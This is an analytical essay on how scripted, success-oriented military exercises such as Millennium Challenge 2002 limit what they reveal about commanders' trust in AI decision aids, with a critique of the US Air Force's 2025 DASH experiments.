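# Success-oriented military exercises and what they can show about commanders' trust in AI

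## What military exercises and trust experiments are meant to find out

Armed forces hold exercises to rehearse for war and run experiments to learn whether a new weapon, organization or piece of software improves the way they fight. Many of these events now include AI decision aids, software that gives commanders or their staffs assessments, warnings or recommended actions. The organizers want to know whether the software works and how far officers will trust it once a war begins. Trust is harder to learn about because the organizers must infer how officers will act in combat from a peacetime event with a timetable and a safety officer.

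In a hypothetical command post exercise, a division staff spends two days working with an AI planner. It proposes courses of action, which are candidate plans for reaching a military objective, and a commander may accept, change or reject each one. The planner makes thirty recommendations, and the staff accepts all thirty. The officers who ran the exercise then write that commanders trust the planner.

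That sentence would matter little if it applied only to those two days. For it to apply to war, several things must be true that a tally of acceptances cannot establish. The staff must have accepted the plans because they trusted the planner, rather than because the schedule left no time for anything else. They must also have been able to spot a bad plan. Other officers, using a later version of the software against an enemy trying to mislead it, would have to act the same way and be right to do so.

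Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported in July that the US Air Force had observed faster decisions and better teaming between people and machines in a battle management experiment. Faster decisions are a benefit, but decisions get faster whether officers check a recommendation quickly or don't check it at all. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, treated trust as something the Air Force still has to build through new doctrine, training and permissions. The war against Iran has made trust in AI more consequential. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argued that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations.

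### How a recommendation reaches the commander

The Maven Smart System, the US military's best-known decision aid, grew out of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recounts how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with technology companies through an exercise series named Scarlet Dragon. John Cogbill, one of the corps's generals, said at a conference covered by MeriTalk (2024) that the original idea was to take in surveillance data, run AI on it to find possible targets, and pass those targets digitally to a shooter. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes a longer chain, which starts by combining data from satellites, drones, ground radar, intercepted signals and even social media posts into a single picture of the battlefield. The software then nominates targets, finds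 a nearby weapon that could strike each one, relays the tasking and afterwards helps assess the damage.

People sit between those steps, though fewer than before. In the older process, soldiers collected and processed the data by hand, sought permission, matched munitions to targets and granted permission to fire, according to CSET work cited in the Army Times article *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a team of 20 using Maven did what had required 2,000 people in 2003. The ultimate goal, according to the CSET analysis that Army Times covered, is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If a team of 20 split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

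Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco open with a promise from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This promise is about authority, but an officer with the authority to refuse an AI system's recommendations can still fail to examine them.

Planning in a headquarters is slower. Staff officers study the mission, draft several courses of action, compare them and brief the commander, who picks or amends one. The staff then turns the decision into an order. An AI planner helps with drafting and comparing the courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that people find it hard to independently verify recommendations from aids that rank courses of action. The commander often sees the planner's work only after a staff officer has decided that it is good enough to brief. In the invented exercise,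 the staff accepted the planner's work, but the write-up attributed the acceptance to commanders. A commander who approved the resulting plans may have trusted the operations officer without thinking about the software.

### Trust, reliance, deference and calibration

"Trust" has no single settled meaning in the Pentagon. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, predicted that lawyers and compliance officers would define it in terms of explainability and assurances that a human stays in the loop, and warned that such definitions compete with others. Researchers who study how people work with machines use more exact terms.

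In their review of the field, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behavior, what the person does with the help offered. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about the software shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all interfere. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it. In a busy command post, an officer can also easily end up accepting a plan they doubt because nobody has two hours to write another.

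The thirty acceptances therefore show reliance, and trust is one possible cause. Adding a questionnaire would not establish whether trust was the cause. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others caught 18.7 percent, the opposite of what their scores would suggest.

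Newer evidence supports this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from what they believed to be an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Average trust in AI was almost identical, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from zero to one. Yet the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Participants' attitudes toward AI had no detectable effect on how often they made this error.

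Deference is narrower than reliance, and means accepting advice without a check that could have led to its rejection. Suppose two staff officers each approve the planner's route for a supply convoy. One first compares it with the latest engineer reports and would have refused it if a bridge had been down. The other approves it without checking. Only the second officer deferred, but the exercise log has the same entry for both.

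Deference is sometimes appropriate; few people recompute what a calculator returns. Whether it is depends on calibration, the match between how far people trust or rely on an aid and how reliable that aid is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which can lead to disuse. They also define resolution, which is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes good performance from bad, and specificity, which is how closely it follows a particular function or moment. An officer whose trust is highly specific might rely on the planner for fuel estimates and doubt its predictions of enemy movement, or doubt everything on a morning when the sensor feed is stale. The staff in the invented exercise accepted everything on both days. Staff with perfectly calibrated trust would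 do that if the planner was right all thirty times, but staff who paid no attention to its reliability would do the same however it performed.

The error that worries military researchers most is automation bias. People commit an error of commission when they act on wrong automated advice. For example, an AI planner recommends sending a battalion over a bridge that the enemy has destroyed, and the staff approves. People commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, an armored column approaches through a valley that no sensor covers, the planner issues no warning, and the staff doesn't check the valley. A log of accepted and rejected recommendations would miss errors of omission, because there was no recommendation to record. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own experiment, which captured only errors of commission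 because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Three purposes of defense experiments

Whether an exercise can provide evidence about commanders' trust in AI depends on what its organizers designed it to do. Alberts and Hayes (2002), in *Code of Best Practice for Experimentation*, a handbook for the US Department of Defense, distinguish three purposes for experiments: discovery, hypothesis testing and demonstration. A later tutorial at I/ITSEC, a military training and simulation conference, used their definitions.

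In a discovery experiment, people receive something new and observers watch what they do with it. Alberts and Hayes relate that, when satellite navigation was new, a Marine battalion reportedly got GPS receivers and a few days to work out how to use them before going through the standard exercise at Twentynine Palms in California. The Marine Corps already knew how battalions performed in that exercise, so observers had a baseline. Discovery experiments generate ideas and reveal some of the conditions under which an innovation helps, but they usually involve too few trials and too little control to establish cause and effect.

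To test a hypothesis, researchers vary one factor, hold the others steady and see whether the outcome changes. The Command Post of the Future program, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested whether tailored visual displays gave officers a richer understanding of a situation than standard military maps did. The makers of both displays worked from the same information, the participants were active-duty officers with at least ten years of service, and everyone had limited time to absorb the material. The researchers found a significant difference. They had included those conditions in the hypothesis, so readers can see that the result may not apply to a lieutenant with two years of service. Alberts and Hayes also insist on a baseline, a record of how people do the task without the innovation. Without one, they say, researchers can't tell whether the innovation brings any benefit.

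A demonstration shows people something that is already known but that they have not yet seen. The organizers choose mature technology and arrange the scenario and participants so that the technology performs well, under what Alberts and Hayes call "carefully orchestrated conditions". Alberts and Hayes say such events are not meant to produce new knowledge. They also warn that failing to record the conditions leads to unrealistic expectations. More than once, they write, the department moved a capability built for a demonstration into a very different context, where it failed.

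By these definitions, the two-day exercise is a demonstration, or at most a loose discovery experiment. Nobody varied anything, and no second staff worked the same problems without the planner. Those limits would not matter if the write-up had claimed only that a staff can plan a division's operations with this software. But it makes a claim about trust, and a demonstration recreates a known truth. No earlier experiment had established that officers reject this planner's bad plans, so the exercise could not demonstrate that they do.

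A single success proves that something is possible, but estimating a rate requires a count of the occasions on which it might have gone wrong, chosen without regard to how they would turn out. Suppose that two of the thirty recommendations were bad and that the staff accepted both. If *p* is the chance that this staff rejects a bad recommendation, and the two decisions were independent, the chance of two acceptances is (1 − *p*)², which stays above 5 percent for every *p* up to about 78 percent. By the usual statistical standard, then, the record is consistent with a staff that never catches a bad plan and with one that catches three out of four. Even that range may be too narrow, because the same tired major may have reviewed both plans, in which case the decisions were not independent. If all thirty recommendations were sound, the staff had no bad ones to reject, and *p* could be anything.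 Alberts and Hayes ask for replication for related reasons, since a single result may reflect the choice of participants, the scenario or the researchers' own bias.

### Internal and external validity

A finding has internal validity when the supposed cause produced the effect within the study. The write-up of the invented exercise implies that trust led the officers to accept the planner's proposals, but other explanations fit the same log. The exercise director may have told the staff to use the planner, or the planner's sponsor may have been watching. The planner may also have proposed what any competent staff would have chosen, in which case the officers agreed with it and didn't need to trust it. An unaided baseline, which is the performance of comparable people on the same task without the aid, would help test that last possibility.

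External validity concerns whether a study's findings hold beyond the study. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* uses Shadish and colleagues' definition, "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes". *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) builds a formal framework on nearly the same four dimensions, which it labels populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. For a decision aid, these are the people who use it, the system itself, the measure of success and the setting.

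The exercise tested only one staff, but the conclusion was about commanders in general. Groups can differ widely. When West Point cadets and the public did the same task, one group made the error more than twice as often as the other. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so some of the gap could reflect three more years of living with AI, although Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison.

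Even when a study examines the right behavior, its choice of measure can mislead. The exercise staff counted how often advice was accepted, but a commander in war needs to know how much bad advice is accepted. Kahn and colleagues come much closer to measuring this, but their figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of a total that includes trials in which the AI was right. When they kept only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. These rates are more relevant to an army that wants to know how often its officers will follow a bad recommendation.

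It is hard to judge an AI system apart from the setting in which it is used. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* describes how the US Army's V Corps used the fielded Maven system in Warfighter Exercise 26-03 to rehearse a defense in depth against a simulated enemy. Findings from such an artificial setting can still have value, since some of the same habits of mind may operate in war, but the software may perform differently there. AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, as CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* cautions, and an enemy has good reason to create such differences.

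Suppose 29 of the planner's 30 recommendations are sound on exercise data, but decoys and jamming cut that to 20 out of 30 in war. A staff that still accepts every recommendation would carry out ten bad plans instead of one. The officers who wrote up the exercise would have correctly predicted that the staff would keep accepting recommendations, but they would have been wrong to find that reassuring.

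## How exercises come to be scripted for success

Before a staff tests a new AI planner, other people have decided the purpose of the exercise, what the enemy may do and who will judge the outcome. Any of these choices can make success more likely, and most are made for ordinary practical reasons. In a success-oriented exercise, enough of them favor the unit or technology being demonstrated that it will probably succeed.

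### Where planners can protect a result

Planning begins when the sponsor, usually the command or program office paying for the event, writes down what it should achieve. If the objective is to demonstrate software, a staff meets it by using the software throughout, even if the resulting plans are poor. The program office then has a success to show the people who control its budget. The budget motive is an inference, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, heard about similar pressures in Pentagon wargaming. In GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), defense officials said that some in-house teams lack independence from their sponsors. Those teams may bias a game to spare the sponsor embarrassment or to match what senior leaders expect. GAO was studying wargames, in which players make decisions without moving real forces, so applying its findings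 to field exercises is a further inference.

The scenario determines which problems the technology will face. Contractors sometimes run these events, and officials told GAO that contractors have a financial incentive to produce results that favor the sponsor. One combatant command said an aerospace contractor's wargame left it wondering whether the company was using the game to promote systems it sold. Contractors told GAO that they keep their wargaming staff separate from the rest of the business.

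Planners then write rules for the opposing force. An essay in Small Wars Journal complains that the enemy in most training is a role player, often following a script, whose job is to let the visiting unit achieve its training objective. The unit completes its planned tasks, and its commander avoids losing in front of superiors. Commanders presumably welcome that, but the essay's complaint is about poor training, not careers.

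Once play starts, the exercise control staff, often called the white cell, decide who has hit whom. In *Millennium Challenge*, Micah Zenko (2015) describes a ruling from Unified Vision 2001, an earlier event run by the US Joint Forces Command. The control staff told the enemy commander that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. The American side had never known where the missiles were, but the control staff assumed that future sensors would find them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) gives an older example. When Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway, several Japanese carriers were sunk in the game, and the umpires canceled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors.

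The sponsor can still shape an exercise's result when reporting it. After Unified Vision, according to Zenko, Joint Forces Command told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its concepts. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine lieutenant general who had commanded the enemy side, complained that this was untrue. He was promised that the next year's event would be honest free play, in which the opposing side could choose its own actions and could win.

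### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge ran the next year, from July 24 to August 15, 2002. Congress had mandated it, and Joint Forces Command spent two years and $250 million developing it. Zenko, who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, counts 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites.

The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly by knowing more than the enemy and acting on that knowledge sooner. One supporting idea, operational net assessment, was a forerunner of today's decision aids. It combined intelligence from many agencies into a database and a matrix of causes and effects, compiled mostly by hand, so that a commander could anticipate the results of each action.

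In a scenario set in 2007, a Blue team of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell faced a Red team of 90 under Van Riper. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had picked Van Riper as a "devious sort of guy". On the eve of the event, Kernan told reporters that this was free play and that the opposing force "has the ability to win here". But in DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, he predicted that some of the things being tested would fail but most would work.

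Van Riper wrote his account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), within days of the last moves, and the Pentagon released a redacted copy in 2024. The account begins with the planning documents. Under the exercise directive, the purpose was to "demonstrate and assess" the concept. The analysis plan defined success as validation, refinement, modification or revision of the concept, but not rejection.

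The scenario also favored Blue. Red had to document every capability it wanted and show that it could plausibly exist in 2007, while Blue received weapons the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after that, including an airborne laser. By Van Riper's count, Blue's ships fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy would have owned even if deliveries had come a year early. The control staff also skipped 17 days of the scenario, and play began with Blue's fleet already in the Gulf. Red had planned to use those days to lay mines and fire on American ships from merchant vessels.

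Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an invasion was coming however he replied, and decided to strike first. He knew Blue could intercept electronic communications, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. Red then fired missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The barrage overwhelmed the radar system meant to track and intercept it. Van Riper said the attack took five minutes, maybe ten, and by Zenko's account it sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships.

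Kernan still had to stage a live landing by paratroopers and Marines, who were waiting for orders at bases across the country. He directed the control staff to refloat the ships. The staff ruled that four remained destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper's report, the staff reached this number by working backward from the fewest ships Blue needed to continue the exercise.

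Red lost most of its freedom over the next few days. The control staff changed the rules for night operations twice, and the last version let only Blue start fights on land. On July 29 the exercise director began sending instructions straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. One message that day, which Van Riper's report reproduces, set out a plan for clearing Red's air defenses. Red would switch on its surviving radars and absorb Blue's strikes, and if this failed the control staff would turn the defenses off in the simulation. The control staff also barred Red from shooting at Blue's transport aircraft and refused its requests to use chemical weapons. Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the event and stayed on as an adviser.

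The scripting then became more detailed. On August 5 Blue found that it could not muster enough force to take four islands, and the control staff told Red to script the surrender of two of them. Blue was also hunting the Red commander, but its surveillance could not find him in the simulation. The control staff therefore supplied his location each day until a special operations raid killed him on August 9, as scheduled.

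Some participants announced good results. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the head of the event's air and space component reported major success and said stealth aircraft had broken through the enemy's air defenses. The account does not mention that the control staff had told the defenders to switch on their radars, or had planned to switch off whatever survived. It may concern different strikes from those in the July 29 message, but the message still makes any claim about defeating Red's air defenses hard to assess.

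According to Zenko, senior officials told the press that the event had validated all 11 major concepts. Kernan was more careful at a Pentagon briefing in September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He was sending forward only two of the four primary concepts. He called operational net assessment a great idea but said the tools to support it were "not there yet".

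In the opening summary of its 752-page after-action report, *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Later in the report, in a passage that Zenko quotes, the command conceded that it had constrained the opposing force "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory. Van Riper and the organizers thus agreed that the outcome had been scripted.

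### The organizers' defense

Kernan and Van Riper disagreed about why the exercise was scripted. At the September briefing, Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance and blamed much of the scripting on the schedule. Congress had required both live and simulated forces, and the event had to accommodate 11 concepts, 27 joint initiatives and 46 initiatives from the individual services. Because of the war in Afghanistan, the services could spare their C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing zone with a persistent chemical agent, a real force would have waited or gone elsewhere, but these troops could do neither. Kernan said that Van Riper, who had asked not to be told about such constraints, saw only part of the picture. Kernan also regretted using the term "free play".

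He also gave a technical explanation for the sinking of the fleet. The live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes close to shore, and the simulation copied their positions, so the simulated fleet was within sight of Red's launchers. The Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The control staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated self-defense systems because they had been attacking civilian traffic.

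This defense has merit, and it is also a reason not to treat Red's opening victory as proof that a real carrier group would have sunk. A retired naval officer rescored the attack for Van Riper's report after learning that Blue's missiles could not hit air-launched weapons in the simulation. He discounted every hit from those weapons and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship, but he did not correct for the ships' unrealistic positions.

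Refloating the ships was also a sensible way to save the training. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that about a fifth of the participating forces were in live exercises. Those exercises could not have gone ahead realistically without a fleet. Zenko told Jones that a command responsible for running such an event will refloat ships if it has to. But restarting for the sake of training does not make what follows a test of the concept. Joint Forces Command could have recorded the loss as the result of the test and treated the rest as a rehearsal with a known ending. Kernan told reporters that he would rather test concepts in simulation, where an experimenter can stop, reset and run the problem again.

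If his explanation is right, a 36-hour booking for some aircraft was enough to start the scripting, and nobody needed to want a false result. That would mean honest organizers are not enough to prevent scripting.

The command had reason to want good news. GAO's *Military Transformation* (2002), published the month the event ended, found that no recommendation for change from the joint experimentation program had yet been approved. This plausibly added to the pressure, but the records show what the control staff did much more clearly than why they did it.

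### Critics of showcase experiments

In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge (2015) call Millennium Challenge a "poster child" for how not to design or run a wargame, and say that the command's credibility never recovered. Anderson served on the Red team and was hardly neutral, but specialists with no stake in the event have objected more broadly to how wargames are used. Yuna Wong of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, said in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game* (2023) that some organizations want wargames to validate their plans, and that wargames cannot validate anything. In *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* (Gordon, 2023), Becca Wasser, who ran the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, cautioned the department against relying on games alone to argue for a particular concept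 or capability.

Officials across the department similarly told GAO in 2023 that no single wargame should justify a major decision, and that wargames are most useful in a series, alongside exercises and other analysis. GAO also found that the Naval War College and the Marine Corps's wargaming laboratory can resist pressure because they sit outside their sponsors' chain of command, and that federally funded research centers can refuse a job that would compromise their objectivity. GAO did not estimate how often bias changes a result. It recommended that the Pentagon assess the risks of its different wargame providers, and the Pentagon agreed. As of December 2025, GAO still listed that recommendation as open and had received no update on the assessment.

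### Free play at the National Training Center

The US Army has shown that it can run large exercises in which the units being trained often lose. It created the National Training Center, in the California desert, in 1981 to prepare units to "win the first fight", as Modern War Institute puts it. Visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which studies and practices the enemy's role full time. Colonel John Rosenberger wrote that the regiment is seldom defeated. In *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1*, he wrote that the regiment, using technology from the 1960s and 1970s, routinely beat brigades that had the Army's most modern weapons. The opposing force was still winning often enough in 2024 that the center's own podcast devoted an episode to the reasons (Pritt, 2024).

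The most likely reason the Army tolerates these defeats is that the center exists to train units, and a brigade can learn a great deal from losing. A program office that needs a success before the next budget has less to gain from a defeat.

Free play at the center also has limits. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experimentation side of Millennium Challenge, had earlier commanded at the center. He said at the September briefing that the opposing force's soldiers act freely but its commander does not, because the center needs him to create particular conditions for the visiting unit. A defeat is also hard to interpret as evidence about a decision aid. If a brigade follows an AI planner's route into an ambush, the planner may have given bad advice, or the regiment may have outfought a brigade that had a good plan. Still, the visiting staff have a reason to look for flaws in the route before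 they approve it, because a skilled opponent is trying to exploit them.

### What a script does to evidence about trust

Officers in a scripted exercise have less reason to look closely, because they can often tell that the scenario has an intended answer. The psychologist Martin Orne described a similar problem in laboratory experiments. His paper *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) introduced the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants infer what a researcher expects to find. It opens with a remark from 1908 about subjects' "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator". His later summary, *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979), describes the subject as an active participant whose view of the whole situation may profoundly affect what they do.

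A staff testing an AI planner has plenty of cues that the exercise is meant to succeed, such as a watching sponsor or a schedule with no time for a second plan. Most officers would conclude that the scenario only has room for the planner's recommendation. Rejecting it could hold up hundreds of people, so they accept it to keep the exercise moving, and an observer records this as trust in the planner.

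The cues will affect officers differently, because an officer has to notice them and be willing to go along. Some will comply while privately doubting the software, and a questionnaire might detect that doubt. Others may come to trust the software sincerely after watching it succeed all week against an enemy whose defeat the control staff had arranged. They would answer honestly, but the software they trusted would never have faced an opponent free to choose its own actions.

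A script can make it hard to tell from a staff's decisions whether it trusts an AI planner. Suppose that in free play a staff that trusts the planner accepts 95 percent of its recommendations, and a staff that doubts it accepts 50 percent. If each decision is independent, the trusting staff is (0.95/0.50)¹⁰, or about 613, times as likely to accept ten in a row. If the doubting staff guesses that the planner in a scripted exercise supplies the intended answer, it might accept 90 percent. The ratio would then fall to (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7, and an observer who saw ten acceptances would learn little about which staff made them.

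The same difficulty arose with operational net assessment in 2002, although nobody was measuring trust in AI then. Cash told reporters at the September briefing that the experimenters had constrained Blue's staff, telling them in effect "you will use these tools". Because the staff were following an instruction, an observer could not have judged their trust in the tool from their use of it.

Some of the evidence for the tool's value also came from the control staff. Early in the event Blue planned a special operations raid on a terrorist group, and at a review on August 1 Bell cited the raid as evidence that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper's report, the information behind the raid had come directly from a special operations cell within the control staff, who later reverse-engineered the operation to connect it to the tool's database. Van Riper was an angry critic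 by then, but if his account is right, a commander publicly credited a decision aid with information it had not supplied.

The most useful evidence about the tool came from Red's opening attack, before the heaviest scripting began. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, said that the tool had been failing before Red struck and that the staff using it had no idea an attack was coming. According to Cash, Bell sensed the attack in advance because he talked almost constantly with other commanders, and he felt that his staff's recommendations didn't match his instincts. This account is an organizer's recollection, and it fits poorly with the official finding that the attack caught Blue off guard.

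There were warning signs before the attack. According to a mid-July intelligence summary quoted in Van Riper's report, Red seemed to be practicing a near-simultaneous missile strike on an important American target. On July 26 Red rehearsed the attack with about two-thirds of its aircraft, and Blue did not react. Blue's staff may have missed the danger because they relied on a tool that gave no warning, which would be an error of omission, or for the same reasons that staffs missed such dangers before they had the tool. No second staff faced the same attack without the tool, so this event does not show which explanation is right.

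## What recent AI command experiments measured

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Crews worked on military problems with and without AI decision aids, the kind of comparison that Millennium Challenge had lacked. The Air Force published figures for both the people and the software. These figures are better evidence of how fast the software writes plans than of how good the plans are. The official accounts give no figure for how often officers rejected bad plans.

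### How DASH worked

Most participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft during combat. In DASH 1, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a simulated fight with only their existing tools and training. During the event, four companies and a team of military programmers built software for them, which they then used on similar but not identical scenarios. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), calls the unaided run a performance baseline.

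Each event focused on one kind of decision. DASH 1 covered which actions toward something on the battlefield, such as attacking or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. In DASH 2, held in July, the software chose the best available weapon for each target. DASH 3, held in September, added British operators and required whole courses of action. The problems included rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

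Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the later events, said in AFCEA's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the series had two hypotheses. The first was that companies could quickly supply useful software for military decisions. The second was that the Transformational Model, the Air Force's map of more than 50 command decisions, described those decisions well enough for companies to build software to it. Both are sensible for a software buyer to test, but neither is about trust.

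### Speed

With the software, crews in DASH 1 reached decisions in about a seventh of the time, according to Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team then. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews had handled alone. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software in DASH 2 made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people did. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

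Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave reporters a different comparison from DASH 2. The software wrote ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times as fast. By Claude's count, the software produced only about three times as many options as the staff, not 30 times as many, presumably because he was counting over a different period or describing a different tool.

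Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported that in DASH 3 the software produced options in less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Ohlund called the machine's recommendations "up to 90% faster", although a drop from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of more than 94 percent. This small discrepancy does not change the finding that software produces options far faster than people do.

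However, producing options is only part of making a decision. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to read them all. People or software must discard most of them first, and Henley does not describe how the crews did this. The sevenfold gain in DASH 1 is the 2025 figure most relevant to a headquarters because it is the only one that measures people and software reaching decisions together.

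That figure may partly reflect practice, because the battle managers did the unaided run before the run with the software. Practice alone seems unlikely to make a crew seven times faster. If half the crews had started with the software, the Air Force could have estimated how much of the gain came from practice.

### How many of the plans would have worked

Cannon said that software errors in DASH 1 were "on par with human error", and Henley said much the same about DASH 2. But Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" at a conference that September, days after the DASH 2 announcement. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes his example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense pointed out that such subtle errors take more expertise to catch. Claude blamed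 the two-week development period and expected later versions to do better.

Claude's remarks are compatible with the announcement, because people write bad plans too. In the announcement, Henley reported that one adjustment to a single algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Without that adjustment, three in ten of its recommendations were invalid.

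At the same error rate, software that produces many more plans also makes many more errors. If a human team writes ten options and three are bad, a tool that writes 300 options at that rate gives the team 90 bad ones to weed out. The team also gets 210 good options, which is a benefit if it can tell them from the bad ones.

The DASH 3 figures look much better for the software and are the most impressive in the series. Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the plans written by people. Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about these figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

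The organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space or electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and work with unclassified approximations of their usual data. The software received the same briefing material, but the company behind the 97 percent tool had first standardized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents.

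Confusion and unfamiliar problems are common in war, so this was a fair test of how people cope with them, but it was a poor way to estimate how much the software would help a trained staff with a familiar task. Such a staff would probably do better than 48 percent, and the software might do worse than 97 percent with data that nobody had prepared for it.

The comparison also set the best tool against people in general. Seven teams built tools for DASH 3, and picking the highest score favors whichever tool was lucky. If all seven were equally good, each wrote valid plans 80 percent of the time, and the Air Force graded 30 plans from each, the top score would average nearly 90 percent by chance alone. Such luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but it is a reason to expect a lower score if the same tool were tested again.

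The Air Force both ran the experiment and judged the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the criteria for "viable and tactically valid" or reports whether the graders knew which plans the software had written. The precision of the 48 percent figure also depends on the number of plans. If 12 out of 25 were valid, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 30 to 67 percent. If 120 out of 250 were valid, it would run from about 42 to 54 percent. Even a viable course of action would need more work before it could be executed, since generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan.

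The published example of a bad plan from DASH 2 involved clouds, and the rise to 97 percent does not establish that the developers had fixed that fault. In DASH 3 the simulation could not fully represent weather, so people announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the series, told AFCEA that weather was a key focus of DASH 3, while Ohlund said it "wasn't a primary focus". Neither man's published remarks show whether a tool would have lost marks for choosing an infrared weapon in cloud.

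### Acceptance and trust

Bad options cause harm only when someone chooses them, but the official accounts of DASH do not report how many bad options the operators saw or how many they accepted. The Air Force may well have the records, since researchers from its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operator performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2. That event would be a good place to look, because a tool that was wrong three times in ten would have given its users many chances to reject its advice.

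Henley wrote after DASH 3 that "trust in AI steadily increased" as operators gained experience. The evidence was remarks by one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had begun as a skeptic. Nguyen said that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation, and that this had increased Nguyen's trust. Henley described the DASH 1 evidence that the tools improved operators' confidence as anecdotal.

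Nguyen's attitude sounds sensible, since an officer who treats a plan as a starting point is likely to look at it closely. But one lieutenant's quote in a press release cannot show a trend across a group. Measuring a trend would take a questionnaire before and after the event. A rise in trust would also be good news only if the trust was warranted. Seven teams' tools were in the same experiment, so it would be useful to ask whether operators trusted the better ones more.

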